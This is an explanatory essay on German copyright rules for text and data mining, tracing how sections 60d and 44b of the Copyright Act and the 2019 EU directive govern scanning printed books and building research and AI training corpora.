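# Text and data mining in German copyright law: building research and AI training corpora from printed books

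## From a printed book to a corpus: where copyright applies

Text and data mining (TDM) is the automated analysis of works in digital form to obtain information such as patterns, trends and correlations. A literary historian can use it to trace how the vocabulary of German novels changed over a century. An engineer can use it to train a language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Both need a corpus, a collection of texts prepared for automated analysis. If the texts exist only on paper, someone first has to copy the books into digital files.

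In Germany, the Copyright Act of 1965 (Urheberrechtsgesetz, UrhG) gives authors control over copying. Two of its provisions allow copying for text and data mining without the author's permission. Section 60d, added in 2018, covers scientific research, and section 44b, added in 2021, is open to anyone. Mining a printed book requires such a provision, while reading it does not, because a computer has to copy the text to analyse it.

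### What the author controls

Copyright protects a text that is its author's personal intellectual creation. The threshold for written works is low, so practically every novel and most non-fiction meet it. Protection does not require registration. It covers the wording and, in fiction, the invented story, but not facts or ideas. Short extracts can qualify too. In Infopaq (2009), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that eleven consecutive words may be enough if they express the author's own creation.

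Two of the author's rights matter for a corpus. The reproduction right, in section 16 UrhG, is the right to make copies, whether temporary or permanent, by any process and in any number. The usual German definition of a reproduction is any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly (Kleinkopf (2022), *Text- und Data-Mining*). A file on a hard disk meets that definition. The right of making available to the public, in section 19a, covers offering a work so that members of the public can call it up when and where they choose. Putting a scanned novel on an open website is a clear example. The Court of Justice understands "public" as an indeterminate and fairly large number of people.

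Reading is not on the list of reserved acts, even though people buy books to read them. Kleinkopf explains that the Act reaches the reader indirectly, because the author earns from the printing and sale of copies and the price of a copy already pays for the reading. In Raue and Schöch (2024), *Recht und Digital Humanities*, a collection on copyright and computer-based research in the humanities, Katharina de la Durantaye and Benjamin Raue write that scholars and private readers could largely ignore copyright in the age of paper, when it was a matter for publishers. Digital use changed their position, because a device that displays a text normally also copies it, at least into its working memory.

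### The steps of building a corpus

Buying a book or borrowing it from a library does not involve copying it, and a research team can read the book and take notes on what it learns. How the team obtained the book still matters, because the current mining rules require lawful access.

Scanning makes the first copy, an image of each page. The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH), Germany's highest civil court, treated scanning as reproduction in a 2001 judgment, and legal writers agree.

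Optical character recognition (OCR) then turns the images into a new, searchable text file. Kleinkopf concludes that this file is an ordinary reproduction of the book rather than an adaptation, even though the text has gained a new use. OCR aims to render the text faithfully, and copying out a text by hand has always counted as reproduction. The distinction matters because a reproduction needs permission from the start, whereas under section 23 UrhG a person may generally make an adaptation without consent and needs it only to publish or exploit the result. Recognition errors could in theory make the file an adaptation, for instance if the software garbled a passage crucial to a novel's plot, but scattered misread letters do not.

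The team then corrects and normalises the text. It repairs misread characters, rejoins words hyphenated at line ends, and perhaps modernises old spellings. It may also segment the text, putting each word in its own row of a table, and delete words that would only add noise. Kleinkopf treats the segmented file as a slightly altered reproduction because the words are still in the author's order, even though the file no longer looks like prose. Removing articles and prepositions does not change this. Heavier deletion may produce an adaptation, and copyright stops applying once the work is no longer recognisable. The Court of Justice used recognisability as the limit in 2019, in a dispute over a short sample from a sound recording. It was unclear at the time whether the test also applied to books, but the BGH adopted it in 2022 in a case about the design of the Porsche 911.

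Under section 23(3) of the German Copyright Act, changes that mining makes technically necessary do not count as adaptations. Katharina Erler-Fridgen, in her chapter of Raue and Schöch, reads this as covering digitisation, conversion into a machine-readable format and purely technical metadata. How the provision fits with EU law remains unsettled, since the EU's 2001 copyright directive has no separate adaptation right and the Court of Justice treats altered copies as reproductions. Either way, a corpus builder needs a legal basis for each saved version.

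Annotation adds information to the text, such as the grammatical class of each word or a note that a narrator is unreliable. Scholars disagree about whether this adapts the work. Gerald Spindler compared annotation to making an index, which leaves the work untouched. Others think that elaborate linguistic annotation can be an adaptation, even one with copyright of its own, and Kleinkopf considers this possible where annotators interpret a text at length. No German supreme court has decided the point. The dispute matters more for who owns the annotations than for whether the corpus is lawful, because an annotated file of a complete novel contains a copy of the novel either way.

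Each backup of the corpus is a reproduction, and so is each copy transferred to a colleague's machine. Loading a file into working memory also counts, because section 16 includes temporary copies. A separate exception, section 44a, covers fleeting copies that form part of a technical process, serve a network transmission or a lawful use, and have no economic significance of their own. In Infopaq, the Court of Justice added that such copies must disappear automatically, without a person deciding to delete them. The exception does not cover a corpus that a team stores, corrects and reuses for months, although it may cover some of the momentary copies made during an analysis.

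Training a language model adds one more conversion, in which software splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and replaces each with a number. Kleinkopf's reasoning on segmentation applies here too, because the order is intact and the conversion can be reversed, so the string of numbers is still the novel in another notation. During training, the computer loads these strings into memory in batches, often many times over. There is a separate dispute about whether the finished model itself contains copies because it has memorised parts of its training texts.

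### Why counting words is free and the copies are not

The analysis itself needs no permission, whether a person or a program does it. How often a novel uses the word *Heimat*, for example, is a fact, and copyright does not protect facts. The German government took this position in the bill that led to section 60d, and Kleinkopf reports that most copyright scholars share it.

Some scholars concluded that the preparatory copies should be free as well. Under the slogan "the right to read is the right to mine", they argued that if a person may read a thousand books and note what they have in common, a machine should be allowed to do the same. Haimo Schack proposed a new section of the Act that would have placed mining alongside the free use of other people's works, arguing that it does not affect the author's commercial interests. More recently, Alain Strowel has asked whether mining should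 fall outside the reproduction right because it does not use works as works.

Kleinkopf rejects the argument from free information because only the momentary copies in memory serve directly to extract information, while scans, OCR files and annotated texts do so only indirectly. She is also wary of analogies between paper and digital uses. In the Tom Kabinet case of 2019, the Court of Justice refused to extend to e-books a rule that lets people resell used software, though the two transactions look much alike to the buyer. Scanning also differs from reading because it produces a second complete text, which anyone with access could read instead of buying the book. The argument therefore fits the counting much better than the scanning. It has also lost most of its practical importance, since a legislature that writes an exception for mining copies has assumed that those copies need one.

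### Rights in databases

A team that takes texts from an existing digital collection must consider rights in the collection as well as in the books. German law protects databases in two ways. Copyright protects a database as a work if the selection or arrangement of its contents is creative (section 4). A maker who invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents has a separate right under sections 87a and following, and others may not extract a substantial part without permission. This right does not depend on creativity, and it applies even if every text in the collection is out of copyright.

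The finished corpus may itself be protected. Kleinkopf thinks copyright in a corpus is unlikely, partly because researchers analyse it as a whole and its single entries mean little alone. She finds the investment-based database right more plausible. Money spent on collecting data counts towards that right, but money spent on creating data does not, and much of the work on a corpus falls between the two. Maarten Truyens and Patrick Van Eecke regard notes on single words as newly created data, which would not count. Kleinkopf replies that such notes are part of the database's structure, because the analysis software uses them to navigate it.

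### Exceptions and the three-step test

An exception is a rule that allows people to use a protected work without the rightsholder's permission. Where no exception applies, they need a licence. The older German exceptions are of little use for building a corpus. The right to quote covers passages that support the writer's own argument, and the general research exception, section 60c, normally allows researchers to copy no more than 75 per cent of a book, even for their own study. That is a poor basis for research that depends on whole texts, such as a study of how novels end.

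The three-step test limits the copyright exceptions that legislatures may create. It entered the Berne Convention on copyright in 1967 and now also appears in world trade law and in the EU directive of 2001. An exception must meet all three conditions of the test. First, it may apply only in certain special cases. Second, it must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, which roughly means the ways rightsholders ordinarily earn money from it. Third, it must not unreasonably prejudice their legitimate interests, so some harm is acceptable if the purpose justifies it or if the rightsholder receives payment.

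The second condition is the hardest for mining. A public folder of novels would replace sales, but a corpus of the same novels on a closed university server does not. However, publishers can also sell licences for mining, and if such licensing counts as normal exploitation, a free exception competes with it. The answer can differ between making a corpus and passing it on, so Kleinkopf applies the test separately to mining, to archiving a corpus and to its reuse by others.

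### Seventy years after the author's death

None of this applies to books that are out of copyright. Copyright ends seventy years after the author's death (section 64 UrhG), or after the death of the last surviving co-author (section 65), and runs to the end of that calendar year. Thomas Mann died in August 1955, so anyone has been free to scan his 1901 novel *Buddenbrooks* since 1 January 2026. Bertolt Brecht died a year later, so his works follow on 1 January 2027. Günter Grass published *Die Blechtrommel* in 1959 and died in 2015, so that novel stays in copyright until the end of 2085.

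The year of publication is therefore a poor guide to copyright status, and a team with ten thousand titles needs their authors' death dates. It also has to check who else worked on the text. A translation has its own copyright. Dostoevsky died in 1881, but Swetlana Geier, who translated his major novels into German, died in 2010. Scholarly editions of old texts are protected for only 25 years from publication.

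German Commons shows the effect on open collections. It was the largest body of openly licensed German text when Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025) presented it in *The German Commons*, with 154.56 billion tokens in 35.78 million documents from 41 sources. The project accepted only texts whose licences or legal status allow anyone to redistribute and modify them, even commercially. It relied on licence information from libraries and other institutions and did not audit it.

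Gienapp and colleagues do not say how much of their book text is out of copyright, but their token counts allow an estimate. The book collections contain about 51 billion tokens, of which about 98 per cent come from two sources marked as public domain. German-PD has 49.33 billion tokens from the Internet Archive and European national libraries, and a set of digitised books from the British Library has 1.01 billion. This share is approximate because German-PD includes periodicals as well as books. Much of the remainder is old literature. Open-access scholarly books, the main source of recent titles, contribute 0.17 billion tokens, or about a third of one per cent.

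The rest of the corpus is also weighted towards older text. Nearly half of all its tokens come from news, almost entirely historical newspapers, and scientific writing makes up about half a per cent. Gienapp and colleagues list this bias first among the limitations of their corpus and call the addition of contemporary German text paramount. A model trained on the corpus would learn from a great deal of nineteenth-century prose and very little text from recent decades.

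German Commons could not have used a mining exception to close the gap, because it offers its texts for anyone to download, and the German exceptions do not permit general publication of the source texts. Anyone who wants to include a work by Grass or a textbook from the 1980s in a corpus can either obtain a licence from every rightsholder, some of whom nobody can trace, or copy the work under an exception and restrict who may see the files.

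## The first German rule, 2018 to 2021

Until 1 March 2018, German law had no exception written for mining, and the older research exceptions covered mining only in part. Section 53 of the Copyright Act let researchers copy texts for their own scientific use as far as the purpose required, but no supreme court had settled how much of a book they could copy. According to the notes to the government's 2017 reform bill, some legal writers put the limit at 90 per cent. Section 52a let researchers put parts of works online for a limited circle of colleagues. The legislature adopted it in 2003 with an expiry date in 2006 and extended it three times (Bundesregierung, 2022). Neither provision gave a team a secure basis for copying whole books and sharing the result.

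Some teams could argue that the rightsholder had tacitly consented. This argument had some force online, because the BGH held in 2010 that an artist who posts pictures on the web without blocking search engines consents to thumbnails in the search results. It was much weaker for printed novels, since a publisher who sells paper copies does not thereby invite machine copying. A licence was safer, but for a corpus of a thousand titles it could mean tracing and negotiating with dozens of publishers and heirs. Raue (2019), in *Rechtssicherheit für die datengestützte Forschung*, wrote that data-based research suffered from either legal uncertainty or high transaction costs. Researchers could avoid both by using only texts that were out of copyright, but this excluded nearly all post-war literature.

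In 2016 the European Commission proposed an EU-wide mining exception for research. The German legislature did not want to wait for a proposal that might fail, so it based its own rule on the EU's 2001 copyright directive. That directive lets member states create exceptions for scientific research only where the purpose is not commercial. The German rule therefore could not cover research in companies.

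### What the 2018 version allowed

The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Angleichung des Urheberrechts an die aktuellen Erfordernisse der Wissensgesellschaft* (UrhWissG, 2017) gathered the scattered exceptions for teaching, research and libraries into sections 60a to 60h of the Copyright Act. Most of these sections had predecessors, but section 60d, on text and data mining, was new to German law.

Its first subsection allowed researchers to copy "a large number of works", which the Act called the source material, for automated analysis. They could copy each work in full, whereas section 60c capped ordinary research copies at 75 per cent. Anyone doing research, including private scholars and students, could use the exception and could have someone else, such as library staff, do the copying. The version in force since 2021 instead lists who may benefit.

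The government named scanning paper texts as a permitted use. Researchers could scan texts from their institute's library, or texts they had ordered through interlibrary loan, and make them searchable for mining. The section gave them no right to obtain a book.

The Act permitted copying that was "automated and systematic". According to the government's notes, "automated" meant that researchers did not have to process texts by hand, which made large quantities feasible, and "systematic" meant that they could store the copies in a structured way. The government added that mass downloading must not slow a provider's service for other users, but the Act did not include this limit.

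Researchers could build a corpus from the copies "in particular by normalisation, structuring and categorisation". Structuring marks parts such as chapters, and categorising sorts texts by features such as genre or year. The government gave the example of converting PDF documents into XML, a format that labels the parts of a text so that software can find them. Because of the words "in particular", other kinds of preparation could also qualify.

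The user could pursue only non-commercial purposes. According to the government's notes on section 60c, which has the same condition, this depended on the research itself, not on its funding or the type of institution. Privately funded research at a public university could qualify, and research did not become commercial because a scholar published the results with a commercial publisher, even for a fee. A company developing a product for sale fell outside the exception.

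Researchers could share the corpus with a "specifically limited circle of persons" doing research together, and with individual outsiders checking the quality of the research, such as peer reviewers. The permission covered the corpus but not the source material. If page scans counted as copies of the source material, a team could share the corrected text of a novel but not the images a colleague might check it against. The restriction mattered less for small teams, because sharing needs an exception only if the recipients form a "public", and the government thought a small research group often would not.

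Under Section 60g, a publisher could not rely on a licence term that restricted permitted mining to the researcher's disadvantage. This applied only to contracts concluded from 1 March 2018, so a university with an older subscription could remain bound by its terms. Researchers were not allowed to break copy protection themselves, but they could demand that the rightsholder provide a way to make the permitted copies, unless the content was supplied online under a contract.

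In return for the text and data mining exception, section 60h entitled rightsholders to reasonable remuneration. Only a collecting society, which gathers fees for many authors and publishers, could claim it, and the researcher's institution owed the money. For copies, the Act relied on the existing levies on copying devices and storage media. Remuneration for other uses could be a lump sum or be based on a representative sample of use, so a university did not have to report every title. Raue considered the fee unjustified because the exception applied only where researchers already had lawful access, and rightsholders could charge for that access.

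### The duty to delete

Once their research was complete, researchers had to stop sharing the corpus and delete it along with the copies of the source material, including backups and unused files on a disk. They could, however, first transfer everything to a library, archive, museum or educational institution for permanent keeping. The government presented this as a compromise between researchers, who needed the texts to remain available so that others could cite and check their work, and academic publishers, who had a legitimate interest in preventing "parallel article databases".

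Steinhauer's lecture slides, *Die Weiter- und Anschlussverwendung von TDM-Korpora (§ 60d Abs. 3 UrhG)*, examined questions the clause left open. The first was when research is finished. The Act referred to research work and the government's notes to a research project, but much university research has no set end date. Steinhauer quoted the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's plan for his life's work: a theory of society, duration thirty years, costs none. He also asked about a permanent research focus at a university and about research that compares several corpora.

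Stefanie Hagemeier, whose commentary Steinhauer cites, suggested that a team might draw up a full plan before copying. She conceded that a fixed plan seems impossible where methods develop during the work, and warned that researchers might define their projects broadly to keep the privilege for longer. Steinhauer concluded that the constitutional freedom of research leaves the decision to the researcher, up to the limit of obvious abuse. This works for scholars, but it makes the duty hard to enforce, because the researcher who would like to keep the files also decides when the research is over.

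He also asked whether new people may join the team. A "specifically limited circle" could mean a fixed list of names or a group whose membership is clear at any given time. The government's notes on section 60c, which uses the same phrase, support the second, more flexible reading. The government accepted loose research networks in those notes, even if their members work at different institutions, provided nobody else could access the material. A doctoral student who joined in the second year would qualify under that reading.

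The list of permitted recipients for the handover was so broad that it included schools and kindergartens. At a university, the library and the professor's department belong to the same legal body, so a transfer between them might not count as a transfer at all. Based on the purpose of the clause, Steinhauer thought the files had to leave the researchers' own workspace and go to a place that could preserve digital material in the long term. The researchers could not keep a copy.

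Steinhauer's slide on what anyone could do with the archived corpus reads "Nix!" (nothing), or at least nothing that the Act mentioned. From the government's stated reasons, he inferred that both the original team and outsiders could use it to check quotations and results, but not for new research. A second team with a new question would have had to fetch the same books, scan them again and correct the same errors. The archived corpus could not be put online. Steinhauer also had doubts about offering it on the reading terminals that libraries may provide under section 60e, because users may copy up to ten per cent of a work per session. He thought it safer to let people consult the files on screen for checking only.

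Raue thought the deletion duty fitted badly with good scientific practice, under which researchers keep the primary data of empirical studies for at least ten years and open them to people with a legitimate interest in checking them. He also thought it sensible to reuse corpora that had taken much work to prepare. The EU directive of 2019 does not require deletion, and Raue proposed that German researchers should normally deposit finished corpora in a central repository. The repository would have to give them access for follow-up research and, with their agreement, admit others. He accepted the publishers' concern that a badly guarded research corpus could become a shadow library.

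### Experience at Konstanz

In *Text und Data-Mining – juristische Fallstricke und bibliothekarische Handlungsfelder* (2021), Peter Brettschneider, a subject librarian for law at the University of Konstanz, described how the rule worked there. Several research groups had asked the university's library and computing centre for help mining newspaper archives and agency reports. One project counted keywords in press articles to study trends in the coverage of migration.

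Getting usable text was often the largest obstacle. Large German publishers initially quoted the project between 1,000 and 15,000 euros for five years of a newspaper. In some cases a campus licence, which would have let the whole university read the same paper, was much cheaper. But a campus licence did not always help, because the archives often delivered PDF files that are poorly suited to analysis, and the section did not entitle researchers to a particular format. A university could therefore pay twice for the same articles. The 15,000-euro quote eventually fell to 3,500 euros. The researchers accepted partly because the negotiations had already delayed their grant-funded project by several months.

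A British supplier insisted on contract terms giving it usage rights in the resulting publications, the right to review them in advance, and regular access to the university's systems to monitor how the researchers used the data. Other providers banned systematic downloading in their terms and threatened to block a user, or the whole institution, long before anyone had taken a substantial part of the database. Brettschneider saw no legal basis for such blocks where section 60d applied. However, providers could still lawfully use technical means to prevent mining of much of the online material that libraries license.

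One German newspaper publisher argued that the word "automated" limited section 60d to purely automated analysis, so the exception did not cover a researcher who would also read some of the articles herself. Brettschneider rejected this because copyright does not reserve reading to the author, and because a rule that permits the more intensive machine analysis must also permit the less intensive human one. The publisher's interpretation would have excluded practically every project, since someone always has to write the scripts and interpret the output.

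He also found the distinction between source material and corpus impractical. It was unclear how much processing turned source material into a corpus, and whether changing the file format was enough. If a supplier delivered text that was ready for analysis, then on a strict reading the team had no corpus to share and had to fall back on section 60c, which let colleagues see only 15 per cent of a work. The 2021 reform dropped the distinction.

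Brettschneider also reported that many researchers had never heard of section 60d, and that some suppliers took advantage of this by charging for uses that the law already allowed. His evidence comes from one university and concerns news text, so it is weak evidence of how often such disputes occurred elsewhere, and it applies only partly to printed books. A book on a library shelf has no copy protection, and no provider can cut off a team that scans it. Researchers working from paper avoided most of the obstacles at Konstanz, but they had to bear the cost of scanning and correction and had the same duty to delete the result.

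### The evaluation report of 2022

Parliament adopted the 2018 rules with an expiry date of 1 March 2023 and required the government to report on their effects after four years. Steinhauer asked whether everyone would have to delete everything the day after the rules lapsed. In 2021, parliament dropped the expiry date before the evaluation took place. Research institutions and libraries welcomed the certainty, while rightsholders objected that parliament had removed the incentive to negotiate a settlement.

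The Ministry of Justice held a public consultation in the summer of 2021 and received 56 submissions, mainly from associations and the federal states. The federal government reported the results to the Bundestag in May 2022, in paper 20/1825. The report is limited evidence about the first rule because the rewritten section 60d had taken effect on 7 June 2021 and many respondents commented on the new wording.

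There was no count of mining projects. The finding that researchers had made only moderate use of the exception came from two respondents, the German National Library of Science and Technology in Hanover and an advisory council on libraries in Lower Saxony. They said this was because some of the material was not freely available, technical measures protected some of it, and publishers had blocked access over supposed misuse. This matches the account from Konstanz, but two submissions from one federal state are weak evidence for the whole country. One respondent from the rightsholders' side argued that nobody could usefully discuss the effects of the reform unless users had to document what they copied.

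Most respondents who commented on how section 60d worked in general were universities, libraries and research organisations, and they considered it workable. Publishers complained that the 2021 reform had shifted the balance against them. The Börsenverein, the association of the German book trade, wanted to exclude from mining the library copies that publishers have to supply by law, which would have removed a major source of printed books. Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of authors' and performers' organisations, asked for a right to opt out because mined works could be used to develop AI systems that replace their creators, for example in translation. An association of picture agencies pointed out that a company could build a commercial product on an openly released model from non-commercial research.

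STM, the international association of scientific publishers, preferred to wait, since nobody could yet tell how much the rule would matter for AI projects. It wanted publishers and technology companies to be as free as possible to agree on licences for AI-related collections.

Researchers and libraries mainly complained about the rules for corpora after a project ended. The deletion duty was gone by then, and institutions could keep their copies for as long as research or verification required. They still had to stop sharing the corpus when the joint work or the review ended, and several organisations thought this conflicted with the guidelines on good scientific practice. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties organisation, objected that individual researchers had no right to keep their corpora. Others asked for an express right to reuse a stored corpus in new studies. A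 team that wanted to publish its data still needed the rightsholders' consent or had to use derived text formats, which remove so much of a text that copyright no longer protects what is left.

The government replied that storage could be permanent where research required it, but that EU law did not allow permissions that went beyond both the 2001 and the 2019 directives.

The collecting societies, including VG Wort, which represents authors and publishers of texts, negotiated with the federal government and the states over the fee for the first three years, but they had reached no general agreement on mining when the government reported. Since June 2021 the copies themselves have been free of charge. GEMA, the collecting society for music, objected that payment was appropriate given the number of works involved and their value to the digital economy, and VG Wort noted that EU law had not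 required Germany to abolish the fee. Universities and libraries replied that mining from lawful sources involves hardly any use relevant to copyright beyond technically necessary copies. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte added that collecting the fee would cost far more than it was worth.

Overall, the government found no serious problems that needed immediate correction. It suggested that complaints from both sides might mean the legislature had struck a fair balance. The complaints are weak evidence of that, because publishers and universities would probably have objected to almost any compromise, and the report had no figures on how many corpora researchers had built, shared or deleted under the first rule.

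## The EU directive of 2019 and the German rules of 2021

The wording that universities and publishers commented on in 2021 came largely from the EU. *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), known as the DSM Directive after the "digital single market" in its title, gave member states until 7 June 2021 to adapt their laws. Germany met the deadline with an act of 31 May 2021, which added section 44b to the Copyright Act and rewrote section 60d.

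### What the directive requires

Since 2001, EU law had allowed but not required member states to write exceptions for scientific research, and those exceptions did not fit automated analysis well. Journal subscription terms could also rule out mining, even for researchers who had paid for access. The EU legislature described both problems in the directive's recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles, and warned that Europe's position in research could suffer. The directive therefore requires every member state to provide two mining exceptions, one for research (Article 3) and one for everyone (Article 4).

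Both articles use the definition in Article 2(2), which covers every automated technique for analysing digital text and data to obtain information, including but not limited to patterns, trends and correlations. The definition does not depend on who is mining, why, or how many works they analyse, whereas the 2018 German version referred to "a large number of works".

Article 3(1) requires member states to let research organisations and heritage institutions copy works and extract data from databases. The text, as corrected in October 2019, covers copies made "in order to carry out" mining for scientific research. A scan therefore qualifies if someone makes it to prepare such an analysis, even though the scan itself reveals nothing about the text. The institution's reason for acquiring the book does not matter, so a library can use a novel it bought for its readers decades ago.

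The institution must have lawful access to the work. Recital 14 gives subscriptions, open-access licences and content freely available online as examples, and also includes "other lawful means". If an institution subscribes, people attached to it and covered by the subscription also have lawful access. The Spanish version of this recital originally referred to online content available free of charge. The European Union's *Corrección de errores de la Directiva (UE) 2019/790* (2019) changed this to freely available content, shifting the emphasis from price to openness.

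Raue welcomed Article 3 for making the right to mine part of the right to read in research, in a form that contracts cannot override. The slogan had failed as an argument that mining needs no exception, but it describes the new exception fairly well. The exception's weak spot is its requirement of lawful access. Szkalej (2025), in *The Paradox of Lawful Text and Data Mining*, argues that this requirement can restrict research or even make the exception unworkable, because researchers have to ask for permission to access the data before they can rely on a rule meant to spare them from asking. The objection is strongest for databases behind a paywall and much weaker for books already on the university's shelves.

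Under Article 3(2), institutions must store their copies with an appropriate level of security and may keep them for scientific research, including the verification of results. Article 3(3) lets rightsholders protect the security and integrity of the networks and databases that host their works, but only as far as necessary. Article 3 gives rightsholders no right to opt out.

Article 4 allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for mining, for any purpose, but they may keep the copies only for as long as the mining requires. Rightsholders can exclude their works from this exception by expressly reserving the use in an appropriate form, such as machine-readable means for content on the open internet. The EU legislature wanted to give companies and public bodies more legal certainty while leaving rightsholders able to sell mining licences. Under Article 4(4), nothing in Article 4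 affects Article 3, so a reservation cannot stop a university from mining for research.

Article 7 makes contract terms that contradict Article 3 unenforceable. It does not protect Article 4 in this way, because Article 4 lets rightsholders reserve their rights, including by contract. Article 7 also subjects both exceptions to the three-step test.

The two exceptions cover copying and extraction, but not making a work available to the public. A university that wants to share its corpus with a partner elsewhere therefore needs another legal basis if the recipients count as a public. According to Recital 15, joint research and peer review remain covered by the research exception in the EU's older copyright directive, Directive 2001/29/EC, where a member state has adopted it.

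### Section 44b: mining by anyone

The German definition in Section 44b(1) follows Article 2(2) but refers to the analysis of one or more "digital or digitised" works. In the notes to its bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung des Urheberrechts* (2021), the government explained that digitised works are those that first exist in analogue form and that the user digitises in the course of mining. The exception therefore covers the scanning. The government also confirmed that users can still build a corpus, although the new text no longer lists the steps as the 2018 version did.

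Section 44b(2) allows users to copy lawfully accessible works for mining and requires them to delete the copies once they are no longer needed for it. The directive sets the same limit by permitting users to keep copies for as long as necessary. Raue (2020), commenting on the first German draft, thought the explicit duty to delete was clearer. But he objected to the draft's condition that the copying be necessary for the mining, because it would reintroduce the uncertainty that the directive was meant to remove. The bill of March 2021 dropped this condition and allowed copies "for" mining.

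The exception is still limited by purpose. According to the government, it does not cover people who only collect and store content to create a parallel digital archive. Publishers had raised concerns about such archives in 2017, and the response then was a duty to delete.

Under section 44b(3), a rightsholder's reservation for works accessible online takes effect only in machine-readable form. The government reasoned that mining is automated, so software must be able to recognise a reservation without a person reading each page. A rightsholder may put the reservation in a website's legal notice or terms of use if it is machine-readable there too. The courts later had to consider what counts as machine-readable. For works that are not online, other forms are enough, and the directive's recitals mention contracts and unilateral declarations.

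According to the government's notes, though the Act does not spell this out, a reservation takes effect only for the future, so it does not make earlier copies unlawful. In a dispute, the user has to prove that there was no reservation. This is much more work for ten thousand books than for one, so a company building a corpus has good reason to record what it checked and when. The notes also include protection for rightsholders who opt out. For example, a search engine may not rank or display their pages less favourably without an objective reason.

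### Section 60d: mining for research

**Paragraph 1** of section 60d allows copying for text and data mining in scientific research. The definition and the condition of lawful access from section 44b apply, but the duty to delete and the reservation do not. Section 60d is otherwise narrower, because it limits who may benefit and, unlike section 44b, does not cover computer programs. Researchers can rely on either provision, but if they choose section 44b, they must meet all its conditions, including respecting any reservation.

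**Paragraph 2** names research organisations as the main beneficiaries. They are universities, research institutes and other institutions that conduct scientific research. Each must also meet at least one of three criteria:

- it pursues no commercial purposes
- it reinvests all its profits in scientific research
- it acts in the public interest under a mandate that the state recognises.

Public funding or a provision in a statute can indicate such a mandate. Research includes the humanities as well as the natural sciences, and university libraries and research hospitals can qualify. Under the 2018 version, eligibility depended on the individual user's purpose, whereas under this test it depends mainly on the institution. A public university can therefore qualify through its mandate alone, as long as the copying serves scientific research.

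The German definition of a research organisation is shorter than the one in the directive. Under Article 2(1), the organisation's primary goal must be research, or education that also involves research. Section 60d(2) requires only that it conduct research. The government said this tightened the wording without changing the meaning. In *Verwendung von Bibliotheksbeständen für das Text- und Data-Mining, insbesondere für das KI-Training*, a legal opinion for the German library association, Stieper (2025) interprets section 60d in conformity with the directive because it implements Article 3. On that interpretation, an organisation that does a little research alongside its main business should not rely on the shorter German text to qualify.

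The EU legislature wanted universities to work with industry, and recital 11 lets them use a private partner's technology for the mining. Under the last sentence of paragraph 2, the Act excludes a research organisation only if it works with a company that has both a decisive influence on it and preferential access to its results. A university is therefore not excluded if a company finances a project and sees the findings early but has no control over the university. An institute that a company controls is not excluded either, if its results reach everyone at the same time.

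The exclusion typically applies to an institute whose majority shareholder can use its position to obtain the results first. Under recital 12 of the directive, it is enough that control "could result in" such access, and the government's example follows this wording. An institute controlled by a company therefore has reason to prohibit early access for the owner in its rules, not merely to avoid giving it in practice. The exclusion applies only to section 60d, so such an institute can still mine under section 44b, subject to rightholders' reservations and the duty to delete copies.

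Paragraph 3 adds two further groups. The first is heritage institutions: libraries and museums that are open to the public, and archives and film or sound heritage institutions whether or not they are open to the public. National libraries and the archives of public broadcasters are included. The Act does not require heritage institutions to be non-commercial in order to copy. The people attached to them also benefit if they have lawful access to the works.

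The second group is individual researchers who belong to no such institution and pursue no commercial purposes. An independent scholar writing a history of crime fiction can scan novels and mine them just as a professor can, at least as far as the copying is concerned.

Paragraph 4 allows beneficiaries with non-commercial purposes to make the copies available to a specifically limited circle of people for joint research, and to individual third parties who check the quality of the research. They must end this access when the joint research or the review is over. Unlike the 2018 version, the paragraph covers all the copies, so beneficiaries can share the page scans along with the corrected text.

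Paragraph 5 lets research organisations and heritage institutions keep their copies for as long as scientific research or the verification of findings requires, but they must take appropriate precautions against unauthorised use. The government accepted that permanent storage can be necessary, especially where a heritage institution holds the files. Drawing on recital 15, it also said that the precautions must not make mining unreasonably difficult.

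Paragraph 5 does not cover independent researchers. Researchers attached to an organisation may keep copies under the organisation's entitlement, but a private scholar has only the permission in paragraph 1 to copy for mining. Paragraph 1 does not expressly require deletion, but it gives no right to keep a finished corpus for later use. The safest course for a private scholar is to work with a library or university that can keep the files.

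The directive calls for rightsholders, research organisations and heritage institutions to agree on best practice for storage. Recital 15 would also let member states appoint trusted bodies to hold the copies. Section 60d provides for neither, and in 2021 the government promised only to take suitable measures in due course. Institutions therefore had to work out what "appropriate" storage meant.

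Paragraph 6 allows rightsholders to take the measures necessary to protect their networks and databases from mining. In the 2018 version, only the government's notes covered this. A provider could check IP addresses or require users to log in, so that only people with lawful access reach the data. The measures must be proportionate and must not unduly restrict mining. The paragraph hardly matters for scanned books, because copying from paper puts no load on a publisher's server.

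### Contracts and copy protection

According to Stieper, many of German libraries' e-book and database licences expressly exclude mining. Section 60g(1) already prevented rightsholders from relying on such clauses against research mining, so Germany did not have to add anything to implement Article 7. This also answers the objection that rightsholders could use the access condition to rule out mining. As Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* explains, the condition does not let them do so through the terms on which they grant access.

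Older contracts fall outside section 60g, but Article 7 of the directive has no cut-off date. Stieper therefore examines whether the German cut-off date is compatible with EU law, which depends partly on a provision of the directive that preserves earlier legal acts. Some licences also choose foreign law, which raises the question of whether a German library can still invoke section 60g.

Section 60g does not protect general mining under section 44b from contractual bans. The 2021 act likewise extended section 60g to research mining in protected databases, but not to general mining. A clause that forbids mining can therefore bind a company that buys access to a text collection, but not a university that has the same clause in a recent contract.

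The 2021 act also closed a loophole in the rules on copy protection. Researchers' right to be given the means of making permitted copies had not covered works supplied online under a contract, which make up much of what university libraries license. The amended section 95b extends this right to such works, both for general mining and for copies that research organisations and heritage institutions make under section 60d, but it again leaves out independent researchers.

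### The rules side by side

| | Section 60d, 2018 version | Section 60d, current version | Section 44b | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may mine | Anyone doing research | Research organisations, heritage institutions, non-commercial independent researchers | Anyone | Research organisations and heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose | Non-commercial scientific research | Scientific research | Any | Scientific research | Any |
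| Lawful access | Presupposed, but not in the text | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Opt-out by rightsholder | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keeping copies | Until the research ends; then only a library, archive or similar body | As long as research or verification requires; not for independent researchers | As long as the mining requires | For research, including verification, with appropriate security | As long as the mining requires |
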